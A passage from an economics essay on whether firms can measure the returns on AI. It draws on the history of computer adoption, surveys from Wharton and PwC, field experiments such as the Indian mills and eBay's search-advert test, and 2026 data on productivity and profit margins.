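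Early adopters did better over four years. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. But these comparisons cover only businesses that survived. If the worst-hit adopters closed, the survivors' average would overstate the return a firm could have expected when it adopted AI.

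McElheran and colleagues interpret the early losses differently from the model of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, although Brynjolfsson is an author of both papers. In the model, the loss is mostly an accounting error, because the firm is building valuable assets that nobody counts. But much of the loss in the factories that McElheran and colleagues studied appears to have been real. Adopters held more unfinished goods, shed workers and earned lower profits. About half of the productivity loss at older plants was associated with their abandoning management practices that had worked well before. Better accounting might have revealed these problems sooner.

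The data ended in 2022 and did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so the researchers could not say when the gains overtook the losses. A manager would need to know that to decide how long to wait.

### What firms knew about their own computers

Baxter, a supplier of medical products, could estimate its own return on a computer system. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe the system, called ASAP, which let hospitals order supplies electronically. Before ASAP, Baxter's sales staff wrote out orders by hand, at an estimated $25 to $35 each, and a large hospital could place 50,000 orders a year. The system cost $30 million to build and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year. Baxter therefore recovered its investment in roughly two and a half to four years.

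Baxter knew the saving because it knew what it had been doing before and roughly what each order had cost. But the cost per order would have been a poor guide to the total saving. At $25 to $35 each, a hospital's 50,000 orders cost between $1.25 million and $1.75 million a year, so about ten hospitals of that size would account for the whole saving, yet 5,500 hospitals installed the system. Either most hospitals must have placed far fewer orders, or Baxter saved far less on each order than the estimate implied.

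Baxter's managers believed that the system brought even larger benefits through extra sales to those hospitals than through cheaper paperwork. They could measure the savings on paperwork but had to guess at the extra sales, because a hospital that ordered more after installing ASAP might have been growing anyway. Hospitals also saved on storage and handling, which didn't appear in Baxter's accounts.

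"MacroMed", a pseudonym for a large maker of medical products, had more trouble. It bought flexible, computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of products, and it changed pay, scheduling and teamwork at the same time. At first the results fell far short of managers' hopes. They investigated and found that workers were running the new machines like the old ones. One worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products, which had been good advice for the old equipment but wasted the flexibility of the new.

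The company eventually installed the equipment at a new site with a handpicked group of young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. But they couldn't have said how much of the gain came from the computers, since the site, the staff and the working methods had all changed together. Finding out why the first attempt had failed was what helped MacroMed. It learned this by looking at how people worked, and calculating the return on the machinery would not have revealed it.

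Rivals could buy the same machines, but they could not easily copy the way MacroMed used them. Some firms did gain a lead that was hard to copy, which fits part of the hopeful view. But MacroMed's lead came from reorganising its work, and there is no sign that it depended on attributing profit to computers.

The wider growth in computing also didn't depend on firms measuring its returns. Between 1988 and 1992 the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about half, which managers could see without knowing what their existing computers had earned. At the firms that Hitt and Brynjolfsson studied, computers rose from 1.9% to 5.7% of value added, measured at constant prices. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite research by Vijay Gurbaxani and Haim Mendelson, who found that falling prices explained most of the growth in computer purchases by the 1980s.

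Measured productivity growth in the US picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Economists estimated that computers were then adding 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points a year to the growth of output, compared with about 0.3 points in the 1970s and 1980s. They used a method called growth accounting, in which they assumed that computers earned a normal return and calculated their contribution from how much firms bought and how fast prices fell. They didn't use firms' own measurements of what computers earned. For example, US spending on computer hardware was about 1.4% of GDP in 1997, and quality-adjusted prices were falling by about 25% a year. Continuing to spend the same share of GDP therefore added about 1.4% × 25%, or 0.35 percentage points, to growth each year.

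Economists still disagree about how much of the later gain came from using computers rather than making them. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues found little evidence that productivity grew faster after the late 1990s in the manufacturing industries that used IT most heavily. Where output per worker rose faster, output fell and employment fell even more.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that the large long-run returns they found may partly explain why firms bought so many computers in the late 1990s. If so, managers had noticed that computers paid off, but company spending figures don't show whether they measured the return, copied successful rivals or relied on their own impressions. The timing gives some indication, because many firms gained from computers before anyone had reliable evidence of the gain. Firms in the economists' samples were already earning good returns between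 1988 and 1992, while researchers were still debating whether computers paid off at all.

The way firms evaluate AI today also suggests that they never fully learned to measure the returns on computers. If large companies had become good at this by 2000, they should have had the staff and methods to do the same for AI. Yet in the surveys of 2025 and 2026, executives disagreed about whether AI had paid off, and many reported returns that their companies had not measured. Companies may have become better at evaluating particular kinds of project, such as electronic ordering, without gaining a general skill they could apply to a new technology.

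### How far AI resembles computers

AI shares the features that made the return on computers hard to measure. Firms often have to reorganise work before AI raises profit, competitors can buy the same tools, and the effect on profit is small compared with other influences. The history of computers therefore gives some support to each of the main views. Returns differed widely, and how firms were organised explained part of the difference, as advocates of measurement would expect. The sceptics were right that a single firm would have struggled to isolate the effect on profit. Many firms also gained without measuring, which supports those who think measurement is unnecessary.

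In some ways, firms can evaluate AI more easily than they could evaluate earlier computer technology. AI suppliers meter each request, whereas a company that bought a personal computer in 1988 knew only what the machine had cost. Experiments are also easier to run. The online retailer could show its chatbot to a random half of its shoppers by changing a setting, while MacroMed had to build a new site to find out what its equipment could do. Most firms rent AI by the month, so they can stop paying for a tool that fails, but Baxter had to commit $30 million before it received any electronic orders.

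These advantages help most with effects that appear quickly. If AI follows the pattern of computers, a two-month experiment will measure the early return, which barely covers the cost, and miss the later return, which is several times larger. To measure the later return, the firm would have to keep some branches on the old system for five years or more. The branches with AI would have to reorganise their work in the meantime, so the experiment would measure the combined effect of AI and reorganisation.

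Faster change makes such a long test harder to use. When the price of computing power fell by 25% a year, it took about eight years to fall by 90%. The price of a token has fallen that far since 2023, while the models have improved a great deal. A bank that began a five-year trial in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would have a reliable answer in 2026, but only about software that nobody would still consider buying. If it updated the AI during the trial, it would learn whether five years of using AI had paid off, but not whether the version on sale in 2026 was worth its price.

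## Do firms that measure perform better?

Some firms gained far more from computers than others, but there is little evidence that measuring the returns was the reason. AI could be different, because in two surveys published in 2026, companies that tracked its results in certain ways also reported much higher returns.

### What the AI surveys compare

The Wharton School's 2026 survey on AI, run with GBK Collective, covered 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies. Business Wire reports that 80% of the leaders called the return on AI positive and 28% called it strongly positive. Of the departments that measured AI against growth, 35% reported strong returns, compared with 13% of those that measured only efficiency.

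Both groups of departments measure something, so the comparison can't show whether measuring is better than not measuring. What a department can measure also depends on its work, since a sales team can count new customers but a payroll team can't. If AI is more useful in sales, the departments that measure growth will report better returns whatever they choose to count.

The same survey found gaps of similar size or larger for choices that have little to do with measurement.

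| Groups compared | Share reporting strong returns |
|---|---|
| Measure AI against growth / against efficiency alone | 35% / 13% |
| Have a chief AI officer / gave the job to an existing executive | 58% / 24% |
| Have one approved AI platform / still experimenting | 50% / 9% |

Companies probably settle on one platform once their experiments have gone well, so the last gap partly reflects how far along they are. The gap between growth and efficiency could arise in a similar way. Suppose that what a department measures has no effect on its returns. Half of all departments are well run, and 40% of these earn strong returns, compared with 8% of the rest. If 84% of the well-run departments measure growth and only 16% of the others do, the survey would find:

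strong returns among those measuring growth = 0.84 × 40% + 0.16 × 8% ≈ 35%

strong returns among those measuring efficiency = 0.16 × 40% + 0.84 × 8% ≈ 13%

These figures match the survey's, even though measurement had no effect. Good management could explain the whole gap only if it were closely tied to the choice of measure. Success can also come before measurement, since a department whose AI has brought in new customers has a good reason to start counting them.

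The returns are also the respondents' own estimates. One of the leaders of the previous year's survey told Knowledge at Wharton that it gave "a very good sense for the vibe". Such a survey can show respondents' general impressions of their returns, but it can't verify them.

PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* (2026) reports an even larger gap. PwC, which sells AI consulting, surveyed 1,217 senior executives in October and November 2025, most of them at listed companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It asked how much of their revenue and cost savings came from AI and adjusted the answers for each company's sector. It also asked about 60 management and investment practices and combined the answers into an index of "AI fitness". The most AI-fit companies reported gains from AI 7.2 times as high as those of other companies.

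A ratio like this doesn't show how large the gains were. It would be 7.2 if AI accounted for 3.6% of revenue at the fittest companies and 0.5% at the rest, or for 0.36% and 0.05%. The index also counts how widely a company uses AI, and wider use gives a company more revenue to credit to AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was more common at more productive firms, so the heavy users may have been more productive before they started using it.

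PwC found that the companies with the largest gains from AI were more likely to systematically track its impact on the business. But tracking may raise the reported gain without raising the real one. If two companies each save $5 million but only one records the savings, the other's executive may report none.

The gains also don't account for what the companies spent. Those with the largest gains invested 2.5 times as much of their revenue in AI as the others did. If the most AI-fit companies did too, their gain per dollar was about 2.9 times as high as the others', compared with 7.2 times before accounting for spending.

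Even among the companies with the largest gains, only 28% said they reviewed their AI projects to a large extent in order to end some. Most of these companies therefore seem to have done well without relying much on moving money out of projects that fail, which the hopeful view depends on.

### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Well-run firms are more likely to choose to measure, which makes it hard to tell whether measuring improves performance. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert et al., 2011) describes an experiment at cotton mills in western India. The researchers offered free management consulting to 66 firms, and 17 accepted. They randomly assigned 14 plants from these firms to treatment and six to a control group.

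At all 20 plants, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems. They set up ways to keep measuring output, efficiency, quality, inventory and energy use, and gave each plant a detailed report on its performance. They then spent four more months at the 14 treatment plants, helping managers adopt as many of 38 standard practices as possible, such as holding daily quality meetings and recording why machines broke down.

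Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth. But only 29% monitored these records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way to analyse them and act on the results.

The treatment plants went from using 26% of the 38 practices to using 63%, while the control plants' share rose by only 12 percentage points. Productivity rose by 11% as a result, according to the early version of the paper, or by 17% in the first year, according to the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2013. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants. Innovation Growth Lab puts the increase in profit at about $325,000 a year. The consulting would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

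With only 17 firms, luck could have produced a large difference between the groups. The researchers therefore recalculated the result for each of the 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treated firms out of 17. They counted an effect as real only if it fell outside the middle 95% of those results. They also had about 100 weeks of data from each plant, taken from the machines' logs, which helped average out bad weeks.

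This is strong evidence that the full set of changes worked, but measurement was only part of it. Managers also tidied the factory floor, serviced machines regularly, sorted the yarn and tied pay to performance. Because the control plants received the new measurements too, the 17% gain mainly reflects what the treatment plants did beyond measuring. If better numbers and a written diagnosis had been enough, the control plants should have improved about as much. Their defects did fall slightly, but every plant in the experiment received the diagnosis, so the comparison can't show its effect by itself.

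Measurement may still have been necessary. Many owners had seen no need for quality control because they believed their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. Better records also let owners monitor their plant managers, whom they then trusted with more decisions.

### Start-ups and American factories

The Indian mills measured defects and stocks, but they didn't estimate what would have happened without a particular change. A/B tests provide that estimate, so if attribution gives firms an advantage, companies that run these tests should perform better.

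Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed high-technology start-ups, relatively few of which adopted A/B testing software. Those that did gained more page views and released more new product features. In the published version, performance improved by 30% or more.

That is a large effect, but the software was not assigned at random. A start-up that has just raised money might hire engineers, buy testing tools and grow within the same few months, and the growth would look like a result of the testing. Page views also tend to overstate the benefit. Start-ups often use A/B tests to find the web pages that attract the most visits, so page views would rise even if the extra visitors bought nothing.

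The study also found that start-ups with experienced managers benefited more from testing. Older start-ups that tested were more likely to grow large, while younger ones failed sooner. Failing sooner can be useful because the founders stop spending money on a bad idea. Measurement can therefore help an investor with 20 start-ups even when it makes one of them fail sooner.

The broadest evidence comes from *Data in Action*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran, which used Census Bureau data on more than 18,000 American factories in 2005 and 2010 to study how far each one collected data and used it to make decisions. The share of factories that made decisions this way rose from 11% to 30% in those five years, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Uneven Rise of Data-Driven Decision Making*. These factories tended to be larger, have more IT and employ more graduates,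 so a simple comparison with other factories would attribute the effects of all three to the use of data.

Brynjolfsson and McElheran reduced this problem by comparing changes within the same plants over time and controlling for IT and other management practices. Plants that adopted data-driven decision-making during the period produced about 3% more value added than plants that did not, using the same labour, capital and other inputs. Their performance improved only after they adopted the practice, which makes it less likely that success led to adoption. The advantage shrank over time, contrary to the prediction that firms that measure well will pull further ahead.

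This study comes closest to separating the effect of using data from that of other good management, though a plant that hired a better manager in 2007 might have changed how it made decisions and also improved for other reasons. The study also covers the use of data in general. A plant that tracks scrap by shift and moves its best mechanic to the worst shift is making a data-driven decision without working out how much of its profit any machine caused.

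*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) addresses some of the remaining doubt with a survey of more than 30,000 American plants about predictive analytics, which means using data to forecast such things as demand or breakdowns. Plants that used it had up to $918,000 more in sales than similar competitors. Some plants had collected data because the government required it, not because their managers were unusually keen. Comparing plants on this basis also suggested that predictive analytics raised productivity, although plants in closely regulated industries may differ in other ways. The gains appeared only at plants that combined predictive analytics with something else, such as substantial IT or educated workers.

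### eBay's discovery, and what other advertisers did with it

These studies all compare firms that use their data with firms that don't. In a famous case in online advertising, researchers instead saw how firms responded to the results of a rival's experiment.

Companies often pay search engines to show an advert just above the free link to their website when someone types the company's name. Someone who types "eBay" is probably going to eBay anyway, but these adverts do very well on the usual measures because many people click on them and each click is cheap.

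For several weeks in spring 2012, eBay switched off its adverts on searches containing its name. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who published the results in 2015, found that the adverts had brought almost no extra traffic. eBay stopped buying them and saved more than $50 million a year.

*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) cites later experiments showing that counting clicks can greatly overstate an advert's effect. When no rival was advertising on searches for a company's name, a simple count suggested that the company's own advert raised the chance of a visit by 40 percentage points, but the true effect was 1.4 points. If each click costs 10 cents, 1,000 searches produce 400 clicks for $40 but only 14 extra visits, so each extra visit costs $2.86. A firm that counts the customer queries its AI agent resolves would similarly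 overstate the agent's effect if most of those customers would have found the answer on its website anyway.

Harvard Business Review reported eBay's result on 11 March 2013, and the BBC and The Economist followed. Rao and Simonov used Bing search data to see how roughly 1,000 other advertisers responded. They used firms that regularly faced rivals' adverts on searches for their names as a comparison group, because those firms had less reason to copy eBay. Among firms that, like eBay, had few such rivals, only about 11% stopped advertising on their own names because of the news.

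Some of the other firms may have been right to keep advertising on their own names. A rival that takes the top position on the page captures about 18% of the clicks, and rivals were more likely to advertise on a company's name when the company did not. But a firm that was unsure could have tested this simply by pausing its adverts. Rao and Simonov found no increase in the sudden changes in advertising that such tests would produce.

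Many firms already had the data they needed to measure what their adverts achieved. Of 395 firms that faced little competition on their own names, 72% had sharply changed their advertising at least once, whether as a test or because a budget ran out. Rao and Simonov used these changes to estimate the effect of each firm's adverts, relying only on data the firm could have seen. Most effects were small, at 2 to 4 percentage points, but some were much larger. In the last six months of the data, firms whose adverts did almost nothing were just as likely to advertise as firms whose adverts worked well.

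Rao and Simonov suspect a conflict of interest. Marketing managers are best placed to run the test, but a bad result would reveal their past mistakes and could shrink their budgets. A finance chief would have more reason to want the answer. The sums may also have been too small to bother with, because clicks on a company's own name are cheap and few firms attract as many searches as eBay. The same explanations could apply to AI, where the head of an AI programme often reports on its success and the typical firm spends little.

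Copying eBay without a test could also have been a mistake. Golden and Horton (2021) report an experiment in which another company paused its search adverts on Google in randomly chosen parts of the United States. It lost customers, but only 63% as many as an estimate without an experiment had predicted. Had the company relied on eBay's result instead, it would have wrongly concluded that the adverts did nothing. Firms therefore can't always use a rival's measurements, and a firm that runs its own tests has an advantage for as long as the others don't.

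### Data that nobody looks at

Marketing managers may have had reasons to avoid the truth, but people can overlook useful data even when their own income depends on it. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow their crop by tying pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. Almost all the farmers had an opinion about how far apart to tie the pods, but about 85% didn't know how large their pods were and wouldn't guess the best size.

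The researchers ran trials on the farmers' own plots, varying the size and spacing of the pods. The farmers' usual spacing was close to the best, but their pod sizes were far from it. They had cut pods of different sizes every season for years, so they could have compared the results, but they hadn't.

Taking part in the trials did little to change the farmers' methods, even though they could see the harvests. They changed only after the researchers gave them a summary of the yields from their own plots for each pod size.

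Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention is costly. In a simplified version, a farmer pays attention to something only if:

chance that it matters × gain if it does > cost of paying attention

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that pod size matters, that getting it right would then be worth $500, and that tracking it would take $20 worth of effort. The expected gain is $10, so the farmer sensibly ignores pod size. If it does matter, the farmer loses $500 and never learns this from experience, because he hasn't tracked pod size. In the full model, the loss can be many times larger than the value of the effort needed to track it.

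The Indian mills that recorded defects but had no plan for using the records were in much the same position. A company that logs every AI session might be too. If it sorts the logs by department because it budgets that way, it may never notice that the tools help new staff and slow down experienced ones. Sorting the same logs by experience might reveal this, while collecting more of them would not. Buying measurement software is therefore worth little unless someone works out which comparisons to make with the data.

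### How large is the advantage?

The most believable estimate of the gain from using data well is the 3% found at American factories. The accounting firm pays $9.6 million in wages and earns $2 million in profit, so its value added is at least $11.6 million. A 3% gain with the same staff would be worth about $350,000 a year. If the firm kept all of it, profit would rise by about 17%, a serious advantage over an otherwise identical rival.

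The factories used data in decisions about everything they did, so a firm that measured only its AI should usually expect a much smaller gain. The firm spends $48,000 a year on AI tools, so it could hardly earn an extra $350,000 just by learning which of them to cancel. It would have to find a much better way to use them.

The 17% figure from India is a more reliable estimate of cause and effect, but most of the improvement came from helping managers change how they worked, not from the new records. The mills were also badly run, so they had much room to improve. The 30% figure for start-ups comes closer to isolating the effect of experiments, but it is based on measures such as page views, and the firms chose whether to test. The gaps in the two AI surveys are larger, but they probably reflect differences between the companies more than the effect of measurement.

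I estimate that measurement alone adds almost nothing, and that measuring and then acting on the results gives firms an advantage of at most a few per cent of output, except in businesses such as online retail that can test cheaply and often. That advantage is enough to make measuring worthwhile for many firms, but it is far smaller than sellers of measurement software imply.

None of these studies randomly assigned which firms could measure the return on their AI. An experiment that did so is feasible but would need many firms. If the growth rate of value added has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, Lehr's rule implies that detecting a 3-point advantage would take 16 × (20 ÷ 3)², or about 710 firms in each group. The total, about 1,420, is nearly three times the number of firms in the experiment that taught start-ups where to use AI.

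## Would better measurement make the whole economy more efficient?

Even a small advantage for firms that measure AI could add up across an economy, but only if those firms produce more from the same resources instead of just earning more. Average productivity can rise in two ways. Firms can become more productive, or workers can move to firms that already are. Economists separate the two with a formula:

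change in average productivity = sum of (old share × change in productivity) + sum of (change in share × new productivity)

Each share is a firm's share of all workers. The first sum measures gains within firms, and the second measures gains from reallocation.

Imagine a town with two accounting firms of 50 people each, where every accountant prepares 100 tax returns a year. One firm learns which uses of AI work, and its productivity rises to 110. It also hires ten people from its rival, so its share grows from 50% to 60%. The town's average is now 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 100, or 106:

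gain within firms = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

gain from reallocation = 0.1 × 110 − 0.1 × 100 = 1

The 6-point total is certain, but how we divide it between the improvement and the move is partly a convention. If the ten people had moved first, their move would have added nothing and the improvement would have added all 6 points. The sixth point depends on both changes, so dividing it raises the same problem as dividing the bank's gain between its AI and its new workflow.

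Now suppose the rival copies the improvement and keeps its staff. Both firms reach 110, and so does the average. Without copying, the average would reach 110 only if the better firm took over all of the town's accounting. In this example, imitation does more for the economy than better firms outcompeting the rest, the process emphasized in the hopeful view.

The likely gains from measurement are smaller than this. American factories that used data in their decisions were found to be 3% more productive than those that didn't. Suppose firms with half of all workers gain that much, and their share of workers then grows to 60%. Average productivity would rise by 1.8%, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over ten years. If every other firm copied them, the gain would be 3%, or about 0.3 points a year.

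### What a profit measure rewards

These calculations assume that the better firm produces more per unit of input. A firm that judges AI by profit may be rewarding something other than productivity. Suppose it prepares 10,000 tax returns a year at a cost of $100 each and charges $120 each, for a profit of $200,000.

| What happens | Profit afterwards | Resources saved at this firm |
|---|---|---|
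| AI cuts the firm's cost per return to $90, and fees stay the same | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| AI identifies clients who never compare prices, and the firm raises its average fee to $130 | $300,000 | None |
| AI cuts every firm's cost to $90, and competition lowers fees to $110 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| AI costs $5 per return and saves no time | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

Like the higher fee, business stealing can raise profit without saving any resources. A firm that lured 5,000 clients from an equally good rival would also add $100,000 to its profit, before the cost of advertising.

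A firm that only compares profit before and after adopting AI would reward the cheaper returns and the higher fees equally. It would also see no benefit when competition passed the savings on to clients. Estimating what profit would have been without AI corrects the second mistake, because the lower fees alone would have cut the firm's profit to $100,000.

But better attribution wouldn't lead the firm to prefer cheaper returns to higher fees, because AI added $100,000 to profit in both cases. Better measurement helps firms find both kinds of project, but the economy gains only from the kind that makes returns cheaper. The retailer's experiment with its shopping chatbot has the same limit, because it couldn't show whether shoppers bought things they would otherwise have gone without or things they would otherwise have bought from another shop.

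Firms tend to favour cost cuts that they can easily count, which may make the economy somewhat more efficient, because a cost cut usually frees labour or materials, while new revenue may be taken from a rival. The economy benefits fully only if the people whose work is no longer needed find other useful work.

Falling profit is also a poor guide to economic efficiency. McKinsey's *Where AI will create value* considers AI agents that move savers' money to whichever bank pays the most interest. About a third of the world's $70 trillion in consumer deposits earns almost none. If 5–10% of that amount moved to the highest rates, banks' profits on deposits could fall by 20% or more. Savers would gain roughly what the banks lost, and the economy might produce about as much as before.

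### Do workers still move to the better firms?

Reallocation helps only if the more productive firms grow. In 2020 the economists Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda published a study of why jobs in the US were moving between businesses less than in earlier decades. Using Census Bureau data, they found that a business with a given productivity advantage was adding fewer workers than a similar business would have added in the past. Differences in productivity had widened, so the decline did not seem to come from businesses becoming more alike, which would have left less reason for jobs to move. The study also found suggestive evidence that this weaker hiring response had held back productivity across the economy.

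In the town with two accounting firms, a weaker response might raise the better firm's share to 55% instead of 60%. The average would then reach 105.5, and the gain from reallocation would be half as large. If American firms still respond this weakly, the hopeful view relies on a link between being better and growing that is weaker than it was in the 1980s.

That study's data end before generative AI, however, and it measures growth by employment. A firm that uses AI well might take on many more clients without hiring anyone. The formula would count this as a gain within the firm, because each worker would produce more.

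More recent evidence is indirect. The labour share, the part of the economy's income that goes to workers, can fall because individual firms pay workers a smaller share of their income, or because business shifts to firms that already do. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that such shifts contributed about as much to the latest decline as they had in earlier periods, which gives no sign that AI has sped them up. But a firm can have a low labour share because it charges high prices, so the finding doesn't show whether business is moving to the most productive firms.

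### How efficient leaders can discourage their rivals

Even if the best firms grow, the economy may not gain for long. Two recent models describe how firms that are unusually good at using information technology could first raise economic growth and later reduce it.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues published one of these models in 2023. In it, firms differ in efficiency and compete to take over products by inventing better versions. The cost of managing many products limits how far even the most efficient firms can expand. When information technology lowers that cost, efficient firms take over more products, and growth jumps because they invent more and produce at lower cost than the firms they replace.

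The trouble comes afterwards, because each inventor now has a tougher opponent. An inventor can charge only as much as customers will pay before they go back to the old version at its lowest possible price:

inventor's price ÷ inventor's cost = improvement in quality × (old producer's cost ÷ inventor's cost)

Suppose each new version is worth 25% more than the old one, and inefficient firms have costs 20% higher than efficient firms. An efficient firm that displaces an inefficient one can charge 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 times its cost, so a third of its revenue is profit.

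| Profit as a share of revenue | From displacing an inefficient firm | From displacing an efficient firm |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient inventor | 33% | 20% |
| Inefficient inventor | 20% | 4% |

If efficient firms hold half of all products, an invention earns an efficient firm about 27% of revenue on average and an inefficient firm 12%. Once efficient firms hold four-fifths, those averages fall to about 23% and 7%. Both kinds of firm then have less reason to invent, so long-run growth slows.

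In Maarten De Ridder's 2024 model, software raises a firm's fixed costs but lowers the cost of supplying each extra unit. Suppose a customer values a leading firm's product at $100 and a newcomer's better one at $110. If each costs $80 to supply, the leader can't charge less than $80 without losing money, so the newcomer can win the customer by charging just under $90, earning about $10 on the sale.

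But if software has cut the leader's cost to $60, the leader can keep the customer by charging just under $70. The newcomer would have to charge less than its own cost to win. The customer gets a better deal than before, which is the early gain. But the newcomer earns nothing from its better product, so fewer firms try to invent one. De Ridder fitted the model to French and American data and found that software and similar assets raised productivity at first and then slowed its growth.

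Measuring AI would have these effects only if several things were also true of it. One is that measurement favours large firms, which it probably does. An online retailer can test a chatbot on 45,000 shoppers for little more than the cost of testing it on 4,500, and it gets a much more precise result.

The advantage would also have to be large to shut inventors out. If good measurement cut the leader's cost by only 3%, to $77.60, the newcomer would still win the customer but would earn about $7.60 instead of $10, which would discourage some inventors.

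The leader's efficiency advantage would also have to last. Both models assume that rivals can't acquire it, but rivals can learn to run randomised rollouts too. Finally, the rivals would have to be an important source of new ideas. An accounting firm gets much of its new technology from AI suppliers that also sell to its competitors, so the economy might lose little if those competitors became less inventive.

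AI itself might fit these models better than measurement does. McKinsey expects competition to pass most productivity gains on to customers, except where AI turns a large part of a firm's variable costs into fixed costs. Such a firm can lower its average costs further by growing, which makes it harder for others to catch up. Renting AI by the token is different because a newcomer can rent the same model without a large investment.

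The models also predict a falling labour share, as business moves to firms that keep more of their revenue as profit. The US labour share outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technology played some part in the decline since the pandemic. It finds less evidence that firms gained market power for other reasons, but cannot rule out that the technology itself gave firms market power. This evidence fits the models, but it would look much the same if firms were replacing workers with machines.

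### Productivity and profit margins in late 2026

So far, large American companies outside technology show little financial gain from AI. Torsten Slok of Apollo compares the seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Fortune (2026) reports that profit margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the seven between early 2023 and early 2026, but stayed around 10% at the rest. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) adds that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising only at the seven.

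In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) reports that profit margins in health care have halved since 2015. Margins have stayed near 6% at makers of everyday consumer goods and near 8% at companies that sell non-essential goods and services. Slok attributes the improvement in other sectors to an ordinary economic recovery, and concludes that the AI boom has raised margins at companies that sell AI but not at those that buy it.

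The sellers' margins are a poor measure of efficiency. If the accounting firm pays $48,000 for AI, the supplier's revenue rises by $48,000 whether the AI is excellent or does nothing.

Competition can keep the buyers' margins flat even if AI has made them much more efficient. Suppose the accounting firm with 100 staff and $20 million in revenue prepares 20,000 returns a year. AI lets it and its rivals do the same work with 20% fewer staff and 20% lower costs, and competition then cuts fees by 20%.

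| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Returns prepared | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff | 100 | 80 |
| Revenue | $20m | $16m |
| Profit | $2m | $1.6m |
| Profit margin | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue per worker | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Returns per worker | 200 | 250 |

Each accountant now prepares 25% more returns, yet neither of Slok's measures has changed. Adjusting revenue for general inflation wouldn't reveal the gain, because the change was in the price of a tax return. Another Fortune article (2026) suggests that AI's payoff might never appear as productivity growth and might instead disappear into "cheaper, more abundant, less valuable output". Cheaper and more plentiful output is how customers benefit from efficiency, though it may look like a failure to an investor.

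A 20% gain is far larger than anything executives report. The simplest explanation for the flat margins is that AI's effects are still small at most companies. Slok's figures are good evidence that companies have not kept a large gain for themselves, though he thinks the payoff may come eventually. According to TechSpot, the Goldman Sachs economist Jan Hatzius expects AI investment to raise both productivity and profits across the economy.

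Listed companies look healthier as a group. *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an analysis by Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at US public companies grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2019. Operating margins rose from about 16% to 18%. Pearce's averages include the technology giants, and his margin figures give more weight to companies with larger sales. If the Magnificent Seven made up a fifth of all sales, a 10-point rise in their margins would raise the average by 2 points even if no other company's margin changed. Pearce and Slok could therefore both be right.

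Official statistics cover the whole economy, including unlisted companies. BLS reports that labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, as output rose and hours worked stayed the same. Quarterly figures are volatile, though, and growth over the full year was 2.4% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

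AI may explain some of the faster growth in US labour productivity, but that growth began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Labour productivity also rises when each worker has more equipment, so building data centres can raise it even before anyone uses them well. Economists also can't observe how the US economy would have grown without AI.

Small effects are hard to detect even in good national statistics. The first official estimate, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, put growth over the year 0.3 percentage points below the revised figure. That revision is larger than the 0.24% gain in sales per employee over three years that American executives credited to AI in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

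The growth is also uneven. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year. In February, the Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the rise in productivity growth since 2022 was larger than the one before the pandemic but came from fewer industries. Within professional services, most of the gains were in computer systems design and a mixed group of other services. These industries include many early users of AI, but also companies that sell it or install it for others.

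At US corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year, while productivity (output per hour) rose by 5.0%. Competition has evidently not forced companies to pass every gain on to customers. But the figures include the companies that sell AI, so they don't contradict Slok's finding about the buyers.

### Output that national accounts can miss

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that official statistics will miss much of what AI produces. National accounts usually estimate how much of a service people received by dividing their spending on it by a price index. This works badly for legal advice, which has no natural unit. Suppose a lawyer charges $150 for a simple will, and a family writes its own with $0.50 of AI instead. The family still has a will, but recorded spending falls by $149.50. Lawyers' average prices may also appear to rise, because only the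 complicated work is left.

People use AI for some work they would never have paid for before. When the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, they commission more reviews, but the accounts record only the $2 spent on each. AI can also create value in one industry and revenue in another. If a hospital uses AI to process its paperwork faster, the clearest evidence may be in its software supplier's sales.

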